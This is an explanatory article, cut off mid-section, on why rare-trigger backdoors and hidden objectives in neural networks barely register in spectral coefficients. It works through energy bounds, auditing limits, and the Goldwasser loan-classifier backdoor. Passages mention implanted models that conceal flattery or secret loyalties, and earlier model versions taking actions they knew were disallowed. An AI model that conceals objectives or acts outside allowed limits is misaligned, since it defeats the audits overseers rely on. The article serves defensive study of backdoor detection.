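# Why rare trigger behaviours barely show in a neural network's data-weighted spectral coefficients

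## Background: networks as sums of orthogonal functions, and behaviours with triggers

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns one or more numbers. Mathematicians can analyse a function by writing it as a weighted sum of simpler functions chosen in advance, much as sound engineers break a recording into pure tones, each with its own loudness. The weights are the function's coefficients, the full list of them is its spectrum, and the method is called spectral analysis. Researchers have applied it to trained networks to learn what they compute without having to interpret their internal parameters one by one.

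Each coefficient is an average over inputs, weighted by their probability. A network may behave normally on almost all inputs and quite differently on a few, either because someone planted the difference or because training happened to produce it. Linear algebra and probability largely determine whether such a difference is visible in the spectrum.

### Functions as vectors

A network with n inputs, each equal to −1 or +1, can receive 2ⁿ different combinations of input values. If the network outputs one number, listing its output for each combination in a fixed order gives a vector of 2ⁿ numbers. Such vectors can be added entry by entry or multiplied by a constant. For a function with only two possible outputs, the vector is the truth table (O'Donnell, 2012, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*). A network with several outputs gives several vectors, which the analyst studies one at a time. With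 a language model, the analyst must first choose a number to study, such as the log-probability of a particular next word or a grader's score for the reply.

Vectors have lengths and angles, and for functions both come from an average. Let D be the input distribution, that is, the probability distribution over inputs that the analyst uses for every average. The inner product of two functions u and v is

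⟨u, v⟩ = E_D[u(x)·v(x)],

which means: draw an input x from D, multiply the two outputs, and average over all draws. Two functions are orthogonal when this average is 0. The inner product of a function with itself is its average squared output, and this plays the part of squared length. If D is uniform over the 2ⁿ inputs, the inner product is the familiar dot product of the two columns divided by 2ⁿ. Under any other D, likely inputs count for more. An input with probability zero does not count at all, so two functions that disagree only on such inputs are the same vector in this geometry.

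An orthonormal basis is a set of functions φ₁, φ₂, … with three properties. Each has average square 1, the product of any two different ones averages to 0, and weighted sums of them can reproduce every function of interest. Suppose then that f = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …, with the weights still unknown. To find the weight c_j, multiply both sides by φ_j and average under D. Every term on the right vanishes except the one with φ_j in it, which leaves

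c_j = E_D[f(x)·φ_j(x)].

This average is the coefficient of f on φ_j. It is large when f and φ_j tend to rise and fall together over inputs from D, and zero when they show no such tendency. No other coefficient enters the formula, so an analyst can estimate one without knowing the rest.

Squaring the sum and averaging gives the second basic formula. The square of f contains a term c_i·c_j·φ_i·φ_j for every pair of basis functions. Under the average, the pairs with i ≠ j contribute nothing and each pair with i = j contributes c_i². Hence

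E_D[f(x)²] = c₁² + c₂² + …

This is Parseval's identity, the Pythagorean theorem for functions. A squared coefficient, or a sum of squared coefficients, is called an energy. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) also uses the word in this sense. The left-hand side does not depend on the basis, so switching to another orthonormal basis for the same D can move energy between coefficients but does not change the total. A function whose only outputs are −1 and +1 has total energy 1.

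Parseval's identity also implies that if an analyst drops some terms from the sum, the average squared error under D equals the energy of the dropped terms. Because this is an average, a shortened sum with a small average error may still be badly wrong on a particular input.

### A worked example: AND of two inputs

Let +1 stand for true and −1 for false. The function AND(x₁, x₂) is +1 when both inputs are +1, and −1 on the other three combinations. Let D be uniform, so that each combination has probability 1/4. The constant 1, the inputs x₁ and x₂, and their product x₁x₂ form an orthonormal basis. The table gives the values of AND and each basis function for all four combinations.

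| Function | (+1, +1) | (+1, −1) | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) | Coefficient | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | | total 1 |
| constant | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| x₁ | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
| x₁x₂ | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1/2 | 1/4 |

Each coefficient comes from multiplying the AND row, entry by entry, by one of the rows below it and averaging the four products:

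- constant: (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −1/2
- x₁: (1 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2
- x₂: (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2
- x₁x₂: (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1/2

So AND = −1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₁x₂/2. On the input (+1, −1), for example, the sum is −1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1, the correct output. The four energies add up to 1, the average of the squared output.

The constant coefficient is the mean output, which is negative because AND is usually false. The coefficients on x₁ and x₂ are positive because AND is more often true when either input is true. The coefficient on x₁x₂ measures the interaction between the inputs, the part of the function that weighting them separately cannot reproduce.

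Some of these numbers depend on how true and false are encoded. O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on functions of this kind, uses −1 for true, which flips the signs of the constant and product coefficients but leaves every energy at 1/4. If the output is instead 1 for true and 0 for false, as in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), all four coefficients have size 1/4 and the total energy is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. This total still equals the function's average square, because the function is now 1 on a quarter of the inputs and 0 on the rest.

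The degree of a basis function is the number of input variables it combines. The constant has degree 0, x₁ and x₂ each have degree 1, and x₁x₂ has degree 2. The degree of a function is the highest degree among the basis functions with non-zero coefficients, so AND has degree 2. The low-degree weight is the total energy at or below a given degree. For AND, it is 1/4 up to degree 0, 3/4 up to degree 1 and 1 up to degree 2.

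### Bases for other kinds of input

The basis in the example extends to any number n of ±1 inputs. Each subset of the inputs has one parity, the product of the inputs in that subset, which equals +1 when an even number of them are −1. Older papers on neural networks call parities Walsh functions. Multiplying two different parities gives a third, because any input that occurs in both is squared and becomes 1. When the inputs are independent and uniform, this third parity averages to 0, which is why the parities are orthonormal. There are 2ⁿ parities, more than a billion for thirty inputs, so people compute the whole list only for small networks.

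Parities stop being orthonormal when the inputs favour one value over the other. For independent inputs, we can instead use a product basis, which O'Donnell describes in general form. We choose an orthonormal basis for each input that includes the constant 1, then take all products of one function from each basis. For a ±1 input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the non-constant function is φ(x) = (x − μ)/σ.

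Suppose in the AND example that each input is true only one time in ten. Then μ = −0.8 and σ = 0.6, so φ equals 3 when the input is true and −1/3 when it is false. The coefficients of AND become −0.98 on the constant, 0.06 on each single input and 0.18 on the pair. Their energies are 0.9604, 0.0036, 0.0036 and 0.0324, which again add up to 1. Only D has changed, but the constant now holds over 96 per cent of the energy, because the spectrum depends on the input distribution as well as the function.

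The same construction works for inputs with more than two possible values, such as a category in a form or a word from a fixed vocabulary. Koriche and Bounia use it for classifiers with discrete features, provided D gives every value of every feature nonzero probability. An input with more than two values has several non-constant basis functions, and there are many ways to choose them. O'Donnell proves that the energy belonging to a given group of inputs is the same for every product basis, so low-degree weight does not depend on the choice.

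Independence matters more, because products across inputs are no longer orthogonal when the inputs depend on one another, as the words of a sentence and the pixels of a photograph do. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) gives a small example with five ±1 variables, in which only four of the 32 possible patterns ever occur. In all four, x₃ and x₄ both equal x₁x₂, and x₅ is +1. If D covers just those four patterns, the average of x₃x₄ is 1, but orthogonality requires 0. The output equals x₃, but it also equals the parity of all five variables, so a careless reader of the coefficients would find a five-way interaction in a function that a single variable predicts.

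An orthonormal basis still exists when the inputs are dependent. The Gram–Schmidt process builds one from any set of functions that spans the space, by taking the functions in order, subtracting from each its overlap with the earlier ones, and rescaling what is left. However, the new basis functions mix different groups of inputs, and degree no longer has its plain meaning. Anyone analysing a language model must therefore choose between a basis that is hard to interpret and an artificial D under which the parts of the input vary independently, such as one that keeps or deletes each word of a prompt by a separate coin toss.

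For continuous inputs, D is usually the Gaussian distribution, and the matching basis consists of Hermite polynomials. For one standard Gaussian input z, they begin 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6. The subtractions make them orthogonal, and the square roots bring each average square to 1. For several independent inputs, products of these polynomials again form a basis. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) uses this expansion for the activation function, the non-linear step inside each neuron. Degree here means the degree of the polynomial, so (z² − 1)/√2 has degree 2 although it involves a single variable. The basis is infinite, and the average squared error between the sum and f shrinks to zero as one adds terms.

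These bases all depend only on D, but a basis can also be fitted to the network being studied. *Learning Orthonormal Bases for Function Spaces* (Kamkari, Nabizadeh and Solomon, 2026) starts from a standard basis and gradually rotates it, using a second neural network to control the rotation, until it suits a stated purpose. In one application, the basis consists of the orthogonal directions of the neural tangent kernel, which records, for each pair of inputs, how far a small training step on one would move the network's output on the other. Rotation preserves lengths, so Parseval's identity still holds in the fitted basis.

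### Why researchers describe trained networks this way

Swingler, in *Opening the Black Box*, computed Walsh coefficients of small networks as they trained, treating each network purely as a map from inputs to outputs. Swingler chose this approach because a network's weights reveal little about its function. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, rearranges the weights but doesn't change the function. The coefficients don't change either, because they depend only on the outputs.

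Trained networks often settle on simple functions that fit their data. Recent work uses the spectrum to define "simple" precisely, as having nearly all of a function's energy at low degree. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) apply this idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*. They measure how well the output holds up when noise disturbs every input at once. This measure equals the sum of the energies, each reduced by a factor that depends on its degree.

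Interactions between features are a second reason. Koriche and Bounia look for a small set of features that largely determines a classifier's decision across the whole input distribution. In their example, a lender's model may depend jointly on income and the debt-to-income ratio, in a way that can't be seen from either figure alone. Such joint dependence appears as energy on pairs and larger groups of features.

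Reing and colleagues apply the method inside the network by treating the neurons of one layer as ±1 inputs (on or off) and the rest of the network as the function. The important coefficients should belong to single neurons if each neuron encodes its own feature, and to groups of neurons if the network spreads a feature over several.

In all three cases the aim is to describe what a network typically does, so it makes sense to weight inputs by their probability. A shortened sum that keeps 99 per cent of the energy is a good summary of typical behaviour, but it is much less clear that it is useful to someone worried about what the network does once in a million inputs.

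### Backdoors, hidden objectives and the notation f = g + h

A backdoor is a deliberately implanted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a fixed phrase in a prompt or a small pattern in the corner of an image. The trigger set T is the set of inputs on which the hidden behaviour is active, and the trigger mass p is the probability under D that an input falls in T. If the trigger is a particular setting of ten bits and D is uniform, then p = 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. With twenty bits, p is about one in a million. Like the coefficients, p depends on D. A phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary conversation may occur in half the prompts of a test written to look for it.

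A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues without disclosing it, on some or all inputs. Hidden objectives overlap with backdoors, but a hidden objective doesn't need a rare trigger, and a backdoor may produce behaviour that hardly counts as pursuing an aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 language models for studying the problem under controlled conditions. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user or secret geopolitical loyalties, and the models do not confess to the behaviour when asked directly.

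Which inputs belong to T has to be tested, because a model may not behave as its designer intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) ran a preregistered check on thirteen AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour more than half the time on prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show it more often than the control model, Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven of the thirteen passed. For the other six, the documented trigger was at best an unreliable guide to where the behaviour occurs.

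A comparison with a control is also the natural way to write the problem down. Let f be the function that the network actually computes, and let g be the intended function, what the network would compute without the hidden behaviour. The difference function is h = f − g, so that

f = g + h.

By definition, h is zero outside T. Its amplitude A is its largest absolute value, which is the most the hidden behaviour changes the output. Real models fit this description only approximately, because the training that implants a behaviour can also slightly shift outputs on unrelated inputs.

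One of Swingler's test functions has this form. On k bits, the output is the number of zeros minus one, except when every bit is a one, in which case the output is k. The rule without its exception is g, which has degree 1. The exception is h, which equals k + 1 on a single input, so A = k + 1 and, under the uniform distribution, p = 2⁻ᵏ. Swingler used the function because it can mislead a learning algorithm, since only one input in 2ᵏ shows that the simple rule is wrong.

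Each coefficient is the average of a function times a basis function, so each coefficient of f is the sum of the corresponding coefficients of g and h. In the AND example, let g always equal −1, and let h equal 2 on the input (+1, +1) and 0 elsewhere, so that p = 1/4 and A = 2 under the uniform distribution. The coefficients of g are −1, 0, 0 and 0, and those of h are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Their sums are the coefficients of f, which are −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Energies do not add in this way, because g and h are not orthogonal and partly cancel in the constant term. Here f, g and h each have total energy 1.

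In this example, anyone who knew that g was constant could work out h from the other three coefficients. A spectral audit, which is an attempt to judge what a model does from its estimated coefficients, is usually harder. The auditor runs the model on a finite sample of inputs, so each estimated coefficient of f has some sampling error. The intended function g has a rich spectrum that the auditor usually does not know, and T may be so small that the sample contains no member of it. How much can the auditor then learn about h from the coefficients of f?

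## How a trigger's probability limits its energy

By Parseval's identity, the average square of h limits the size of its coefficients. Because h is zero outside T, the trigger mass p keeps that average small. These are the only two facts the argument uses, so it applies to any network, behaviour and input distribution.

### The bound on total energy

Split the average of h² into the part that comes from T and the part that comes from all other inputs:

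E_D[h²] = p · E_D[h² | T] + (1 − p) · E_D[h² | outside T].

The second term is 0, because h is zero there. In the first term, h² never exceeds A². Hence

E_D[h²] ≤ p·A².

By Parseval's identity, the total energy of h is at most pA² in every orthonormal basis for D. The energy equals pA² when the hidden behaviour changes the output by the full amount A on every input in T. If the change is smaller on some of those inputs, the energy is p times the average of h² within T.

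In Swingler's test function with 20 bits, the rule g outputs the number of zeros minus one. The exception is the all-ones input, where the rule gives −1 but the function gives 20. The exception therefore changes the output by A = 21 on one input out of 2²⁰, so h has energy 441/1,048,576, or about 4.2·10⁻⁴. Under the uniform distribution, g has mean 9 and variance 5, so its energy is 81 + 5 = 86. The exception has only about five millionths of the energy of the rule.

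### The bounds on a single coefficient

An auditor who reads coefficients one at a time usually faces a tighter limit. Write f̂, ĝ and ĥ for the coefficients of f, g and h on the same basis function φ. Only inputs in T contribute to the last of these:

ĥ = E_D[h·φ] = p · E_D[h·φ | T].

Let sup|φ| be the largest absolute value that φ takes. Then

|ĥ| ≤ p·A·sup|φ|.

A parity takes only the values −1 and +1, so the bound for parities is p·A. *Expository article* (2025), a guide to a theorem by Jean Bourgain, uses the term "1-bounded system" for orthogonal functions on a probability space whose absolute values are at most 1.

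A coefficient reaches the bound when h and φ both have their largest absolute value throughout T and their product keeps the same sign there. This happens in the AND example, where p = 1/4, A = 2 and all four coefficients of h equal 1/2. More generally, suppose D is uniform, the trigger is a particular setting of certain bits, and h is constant on T. Every parity built only from those bits is also constant on T, so its coefficient has size p·A.

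The bound is looser when basis functions take large values. Koriche and Bounia point out that a basis function of a single feature can be as large as 1/√m, where m is the probability of the feature's rarest value. For example, if inputs are independent and each is true one time in ten, φ equals 3 on a true input. If the trigger is that six particular inputs are all true, then p = 10⁻⁶, and the product of the six basis functions equals 3⁶ = 729 on T. The coefficient on that product can therefore reach 729·10⁻⁶·A. Non-constant Hermite polynomials are unbounded, so the bound as written gives no limit on their coefficients.

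The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit that covers every case. It states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. Since φ has average square 1,

|ĥ| ≤ √E_D[h²] · √E_D[φ²] ≤ A·√p.

For p = 10⁻⁶, this limit is A/1000, a thousand times the limit for a parity. To reach it, φ must be proportional to h, so it must equal +1000 or −1000 on T and 0 everywhere else. An auditor would already have to know the trigger to write down such a function.

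Most basis functions lie between these extremes. Let s be the share of φ's average square that comes from inputs in T. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz on T gives |ĥ| ≤ A·√(p·s). This bound is p·A for a parity, which has s = p, and A·√p for a function that is zero outside T, which has s = 1. A coefficient of h can exceed p·A only if s > p, which means that φ's average square is larger on T than over all inputs.

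### A classifier whose label flips

Suppose f and g output only −1 or +1, and the backdoor flips the label on every input in T. Then h = −2g on T, so |h| = 2 there and the energy of h is exactly 4p. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (2021) uses the same identity, that the average squared difference between any two ±1 functions is four times the probability that they disagree. The table compares the energy of h with its largest possible coefficients, where f and g each have a total energy of 1.

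| Trigger mass p | Energy of h (4p) | Largest coefficient on a parity, uniform D (2p) | Largest coefficient in any basis (2√p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4·10⁻⁴ | 2·10⁻⁴ | 0.02 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4·10⁻⁶ | 2·10⁻⁶ | 0.002 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4·10⁻⁸ | 2·10⁻⁸ | 2·10⁻⁴ |

The backdoor adds nothing to the total energy of f, which stays at exactly 1 because every output is still −1 or +1. Expanding the square of g + h shows how this comes about:

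1 = E_D[f²] = E_D[g²] + 2·E_D[g·h] + E_D[h²] = 1 − 4p + 4p.

The overlap between g and h is negative because h always points away from the label g would have given. This overlap exactly cancels the energy of h.

So the backdoor only redistributes energy. In the simplest case, a classifier should copy its first input, g = x₁, under the uniform distribution. The backdoor lowers the coefficient on x₁ from 1 to 1 − 2p, so its energy falls from 1 to 1 − 4p + 4p². The remaining 4p − 4p² moves to other parities, and the trigger's shape determines which ones. For p = 10⁻⁶, about four millionths of the energy moves.

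For other intended functions, the trigger can move more energy, but the amount is still limited. The change in one squared coefficient is f̂² − ĝ² = (f̂ − ĝ)(f̂ + ĝ). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the absolute changes over the whole basis sum to at most the root-mean-square of f − g times that of f + g. The first is 2√p, and the second is 2√(1 − p) because f + g is zero on T and ±2 elsewhere. Half of the change is loss and half is gain, so at most 2√(p(1 − p)) of the energy can move, which is 0.2 per cent at p = 10⁻⁶. The same limit applies to any group of coefficients, including the low-degree weight. As vectors, f and g have length 1, and O'Donnell gives the cosine of the angle between them as 1 − 2p, so at p = 10⁻⁶ they are about a tenth of a degree apart.

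### The cross term

Since f̂ = ĝ + ĥ, the backdoor changes each squared coefficient by

f̂² − ĝ² = 2·ĝ·ĥ + ĥ².

The first part, the cross term, can be much larger than the second, ĥ². Suppose a parity has ĝ = 0.5 and ĥ = 2·10⁻⁶, the largest possible value of ĥ for p = 10⁻⁶. The cross term is then 2·10⁻⁶, and ĥ² is 4·10⁻¹². An auditor might therefore hope to use the cross term.

However, the auditor only observes f̂², which is about 0.250002. The auditor cannot tell from this that the value would be 0.25 without the trigger, because an honest network with ĝ = 0.500002 would produce the same reading. Retraining an honest network from a different random starting point would usually shift its coefficients by far more. Knowing part of g helps little. If the auditor knows that g has no energy above degree 3, any energy above that degree must come from h. But ĝ is zero there, so the cross term is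 also zero, and only ĥ² remains, at no more than 4·10⁻¹² per parity.

An auditor who knows all of g can do better by subtracting ĝ from f̂, which gives ĥ with its sign. Auditors are sometimes close to this position, because many language models on public repositories are public base models that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular purpose. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) treats the base as a reference and looks for backdoors in what the fine-tuning changed, an approach called model diffing. It compares the models' internal activations and translates the main directions of change into lists of words. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next word before converting them into probabilities. On any prompt, the difference in logits directly measures how the output has changed.

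Subtraction removes the cross term but not the limit on ĥ, because averaging the difference still gives inputs in T a weight of only p. Comparing outputs on ordinary prompts reveals the backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger. The base model is also not quite the intended function. *Diff Mining* notes that fine-tuning may have introduced several unknown behaviours, including harmless ones such as a change of style. If legitimate fine-tuning changed a classifier's label on 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, that alone would add 0.04 to the energy of the difference, ten thousand times as much as a backdoor with p = 10⁻⁶ would add.

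### Stronger payloads

A ±1 output limits the amplitude A to 2, but many outputs have a wider range. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of an event's probability to the probability that it does not happen, are unbounded. Since energy grows with the square of A, a large enough change might seem to make up for a rare trigger.

A change of size A = 20 can move the log-odds of a harmful reply from −10 to +10, which raises the reply's probability from about 0.005% to about 99.995%. Few backdoors would need a stronger effect. With p = 10⁻⁶, the energy of h is at most 20²·10⁻⁶ = 4·10⁻⁴.

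For the energy to be of order 1, the amplitude A must be about 1/√p, which is 1,000 at p = 10⁻⁶. A shift of 1,000 in log-odds multiplies the odds by roughly 10⁴³⁴. For a trigger of probability 10⁻⁹, A must be about 32,000. Some language models cannot produce such shifts because they squash every logit into the range from −30 to +30. The log-odds of one word against another is the difference of their logits, so in these models it stays between −60 and +60. A backdoor can therefore change it by at most 120, which limits the energy at p = 10⁻⁶ to 0.0144.

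Even energy of order 1 would stand out only if the intended function had little energy. If the log-odds on ordinary prompts are typically around +5 or −5, then g has energy of about 25, and the backdoor with A = 20 has less than 0.002% of that. It would need an amplitude of 5,000 to match g. Rescaling the output multiplies both energies by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

Some outputs do produce very large amplitudes. The log-probability of a whole reply is a sum over its words, so a particular reply of several hundred words might score −1,000 on ordinary prompts and almost 0 when a backdoor produces it. Then A is about 1,000, and at p = 10⁻⁶ the energy of h is about 1. But g has an energy of about a million, nearly all of it in the constant coefficient. If the score also varies by about 50 between ordinary prompts, the other coefficients of g still have a total energy of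 about 2,500. The auditor must also already suspect the exact reply to choose this output.

### The objection that rare behaviour matters little

One could argue that these bounds are a virtue of the method, because a fair summary of a network should give very little weight to a behaviour that occurs on one in a million inputs.

For predicting average behaviour, that is correct. The low-degree algorithm, described in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), estimates an unknown function's coefficients up to a chosen degree and builds a predictor from them. The predictor is accurate on most inputs whenever the function has nearly all its energy at low degree. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* shows why. If a real-valued function approximates a ±1 function, the probability that its sign is wrong is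 at most the average squared error. A predictor that reproduced g perfectly and ignored the backdoor would have a squared error of 4·10⁻⁶, so it would be wrong on at most four inputs per million. The actual error rate is one per million.

Whether one wrong answer per million is tolerable depends on how much harm it can do. Paul Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment*, an essay on training AI systems to act as people intend, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Developers can then concentrate on average performance and correct bad behaviour by retraining. Formally, the damage an AI system can do before retraining must be small compared with everything at stake. When this condition holds, one wrong answer per million is tolerable. When it doesn't, energy is a poor guide to whether a behaviour is tolerable, because it measures the change in output,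 not the harm it causes. For example, a classifier has h = 2 on an input whether it wrongly approves a loan of a thousand pounds or a billion.

How often a rare behaviour appears also depends on how much the model is used. A behaviour with p = 10⁻⁶ will occur about 1,000 times in a billion prompts drawn from D. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so one prompt from each would reach that total. Tests before release are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing even one trigger of mass 10⁻⁶.

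Jones and colleagues also tested how well typical behaviour predicts the worst case. They generated queries that asked Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely each query was to succeed. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they then forecast the success probability of the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000. A forecast based on the mean and spread of the whole sample was wrong by an average factor of about 250 and underestimated the probability 72 per cent of the time. A forecast based on only the ten highest scores was wrong by a factor of about 50 and underestimated it 34 per cent of the time. Extrapolating from the highest scores works when risk rises gradually from query to query. It can fail for a backdoor with a sharp trigger, because h is exactly zero until the trigger appears.

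Developers already report behaviour at these frequencies. Anthropic reported in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that, in under 0.001 per cent of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed.

Squared error causes a similar difficulty when researchers estimate rare probabilities directly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. If the true value is 10⁻⁹ and a method returns zero, the squared error is only 10⁻¹⁸, which looks almost perfect even though the method has missed the event. They therefore propose a score that depends mainly on the ratio between the estimate and the true value and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. They also stress that a change in the inputs can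 make a rare failure common.

An adversary can cause such a change deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter a few details of any applicant's profile so that the classifier approves the loan. Profiles that contain the trigger must be extremely rare in the bank's ordinary data, or the classifier would fail a routine accuracy test. But every profile submitted by applicants who pay the company for this service contains the trigger. The trigger mass is therefore close to 0 under the bank's test distribution and 1 under the distribution of these applicants' profiles, and coefficients computed under the bank's distribution don't describe how the classifier treats these applicants.

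If a trigger is a string of 20 random lower-case letters, a random string of that length matches it with probability about 5·10⁻²⁹. A billion prompts will almost certainly never contain it by accident, although anyone who knows the string can set off the behaviour every time. When D consists of such random strings, the trigger's energy is at most about 2·10⁻²⁶, even with A = 20.

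## Which coefficients carry the trigger

The bound pA² limits the total energy of h but not how that energy is divided among the coefficients. A million coefficients may each hold a millionth of it, or one may hold nearly all. The division depends on the shape of the trigger set, the input distribution and the basis, as three worked examples show. In each, h equals 1 on T and 0 elsewhere, so the amplitude is 1 and the total energy is exactly p. If a behaviour instead changes the output by A throughout T, every coefficient scales by A and every energy by A².

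### Twenty fixed bits

Let the inputs be independent, uniform ±1 bits, and let the trigger be a particular setting a₁, …, a₂₀ of the first twenty. The factor (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 when xᵢ = aᵢ and 0 otherwise. The product of twenty such factors is therefore 1 on T and 0 elsewhere:

h = (1 + a₁x₁)/2 · (1 + a₂x₂)/2 · … · (1 + a₂₀x₂₀)/2.

Each term in the expansion of this product takes either 1 or aᵢxᵢ from each bracket. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to choose, and each gives a different parity. The twenty halves contribute a common factor of 2⁻²⁰. So h has 2²⁰ non-zero coefficients, each equal to +2⁻²⁰ or −2⁻²⁰, and any parity that includes a bit outside the first twenty has coefficient 0. The energies sum to 2²⁰ · 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 9.5·10⁻⁷, which is p, as Parseval's identity requires.

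No coefficient stands out, because all of them have size p. The energy at each degree therefore depends only on how many coefficients there are. Up to degree 2 there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, with a total energy of 211·p² ≈ 1.9·10⁻¹⁰, or 0.02 per cent of the whole. Degrees 7 to 13, where the parities are most numerous, hold 88 per cent.

If a backdoor flips a label, the difference function may vary within T, which again moves the energy to different coefficients. *Fourier bounds and pseudorandom generators for product tests* (Lee, 2019) uses the rule that when functions of separate inputs are multiplied, their coefficients multiply too. Suppose the intended function copies a further bit, g = x₂₁. Then the difference function is −2x₂₁ times the indicator of T. Each of the 2²⁰ parities gains the factor x₂₁, so its degree rises by one, and the constant coefficient becomes zero. If g depends on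 many further bits in a complicated way, each coefficient splits into many smaller ones.

### Rare tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a prompt has 100 positions, each filled independently with one of 10,000 equally likely tokens, so that any given token has probability q = 10⁻⁴ at any given position. Tokens in real text are neither independent nor equally likely, but assuming independence lets us use a product basis.

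Take first a trigger that consists of one token w at one position. The basis for that position can include the token's standardised indicator, which is the indicator of w minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation:

ψ = (1[token = w] − q)/√(q(1 − q)).

Solving for the indicator gives h = q + √(q(1 − q))·ψ. The constant coefficient is 0.0001, and the coefficient on ψ, which is just under 0.01, accounts for 99.99 per cent of the energy.

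Now let the trigger be three particular tokens at three particular positions, so p = q³ = 10⁻¹². The indicator is a product of three factors of the form q + √(q(1 − q))·ψ, which expands into eight terms.

| Degree | Coefficients | Size of each | Total energy | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3·10⁻²⁰ | 3·10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 3 | 10⁻⁸ | 3·10⁻¹⁶ | 0.03% |
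| 3 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 99.97% |

The degree-3 coefficient is a million times p, whereas no coefficient in the twenty-bit example exceeds p. This is because ψ is large on rare prompts. The average of ψ² must be 1, but ψ is only about −0.01 on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000, so it has to be about 1/√q = 100 on the rest. The product of three such functions is about a million on T. Almost all of the product's average square comes from T, so the coefficient is close to the Cauchy–Schwarz limit of A√p.

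This basis function is in effect a detector for the trigger. The product basis already contains it, but the auditor has to find it among about 1.6·10¹⁷ basis functions of degree 3. One orthonormal basis cannot contain the exact detector for every token, because the standardised indicators of two tokens at the same position have an inner product of about −10⁻⁴ instead of 0. The Gram–Schmidt process removes these overlaps and leaves all but the last few functions close to indicators.

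A different basis would spread the same energy over many more coefficients. For example, if the tokens are numbered from 1 to 10,000, the basis could consist of sines and cosines of that number, scaled so that their average square is 1. These never exceed √2, so a product of three never exceeds 2.83, and no coefficient of the three-token trigger can exceed 2.83·10⁻¹². The energy must then be spread over at least 125 billion coefficients. Almost all of it is still at degree 3, because the energy on each group of positions is the same in every product basis.

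Real triggers often work anywhere in a prompt. If a single token triggers the behaviour at any of the 100 positions, p is about 0.00995, and 98.5 per cent of the energy is in 100 coefficients of degree 1, with values of about 0.0099 each. A three-token phrase that works anywhere can start at 98 positions, and the coefficient for each is close to 10⁻⁶.

The twenty-bit and three-token examples follow the same rule. Suppose the trigger requires m independent conditions, each with probability q. Its indicator is the product of the conditions' indicators, and each of these has a fraction q of its energy on the constant function and 1 − q on the non-constant one. The share of the trigger's energy at degree k is therefore the binomial probability of k successes in m trials with success probability 1 − q. For fair bits, the energy centres on degree m/2, and for rare conditions, nearly all of it is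 at degree m.

The table applies this rule to four triggers with a mass of about 10⁻⁶.

| Conditions | Largest coefficient | Its share of the energy | Share up to degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 inputs, probability 1/2 each | 9.5·10⁻⁷ | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 6 inputs, probability 1/10 each | 7.3·10⁻⁴ | 53% | 0.13% |
| 2 inputs, probability 1/1,000 each | 0.001 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1 input, probability 1/1,000,000 | 0.001 | over 99.99% | 100% |

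The total energy hardly differs from row to row, but the largest coefficient varies a thousandfold.

### A threshold in one direction

A trigger on continuous inputs can resemble a single neuron with a high threshold. In this example, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the behaviour appears when their projection u on a fixed direction exceeds 5. Since u is also a standard Gaussian, the trigger mass is p = P(u > 5) ≈ 2.87·10⁻⁷.

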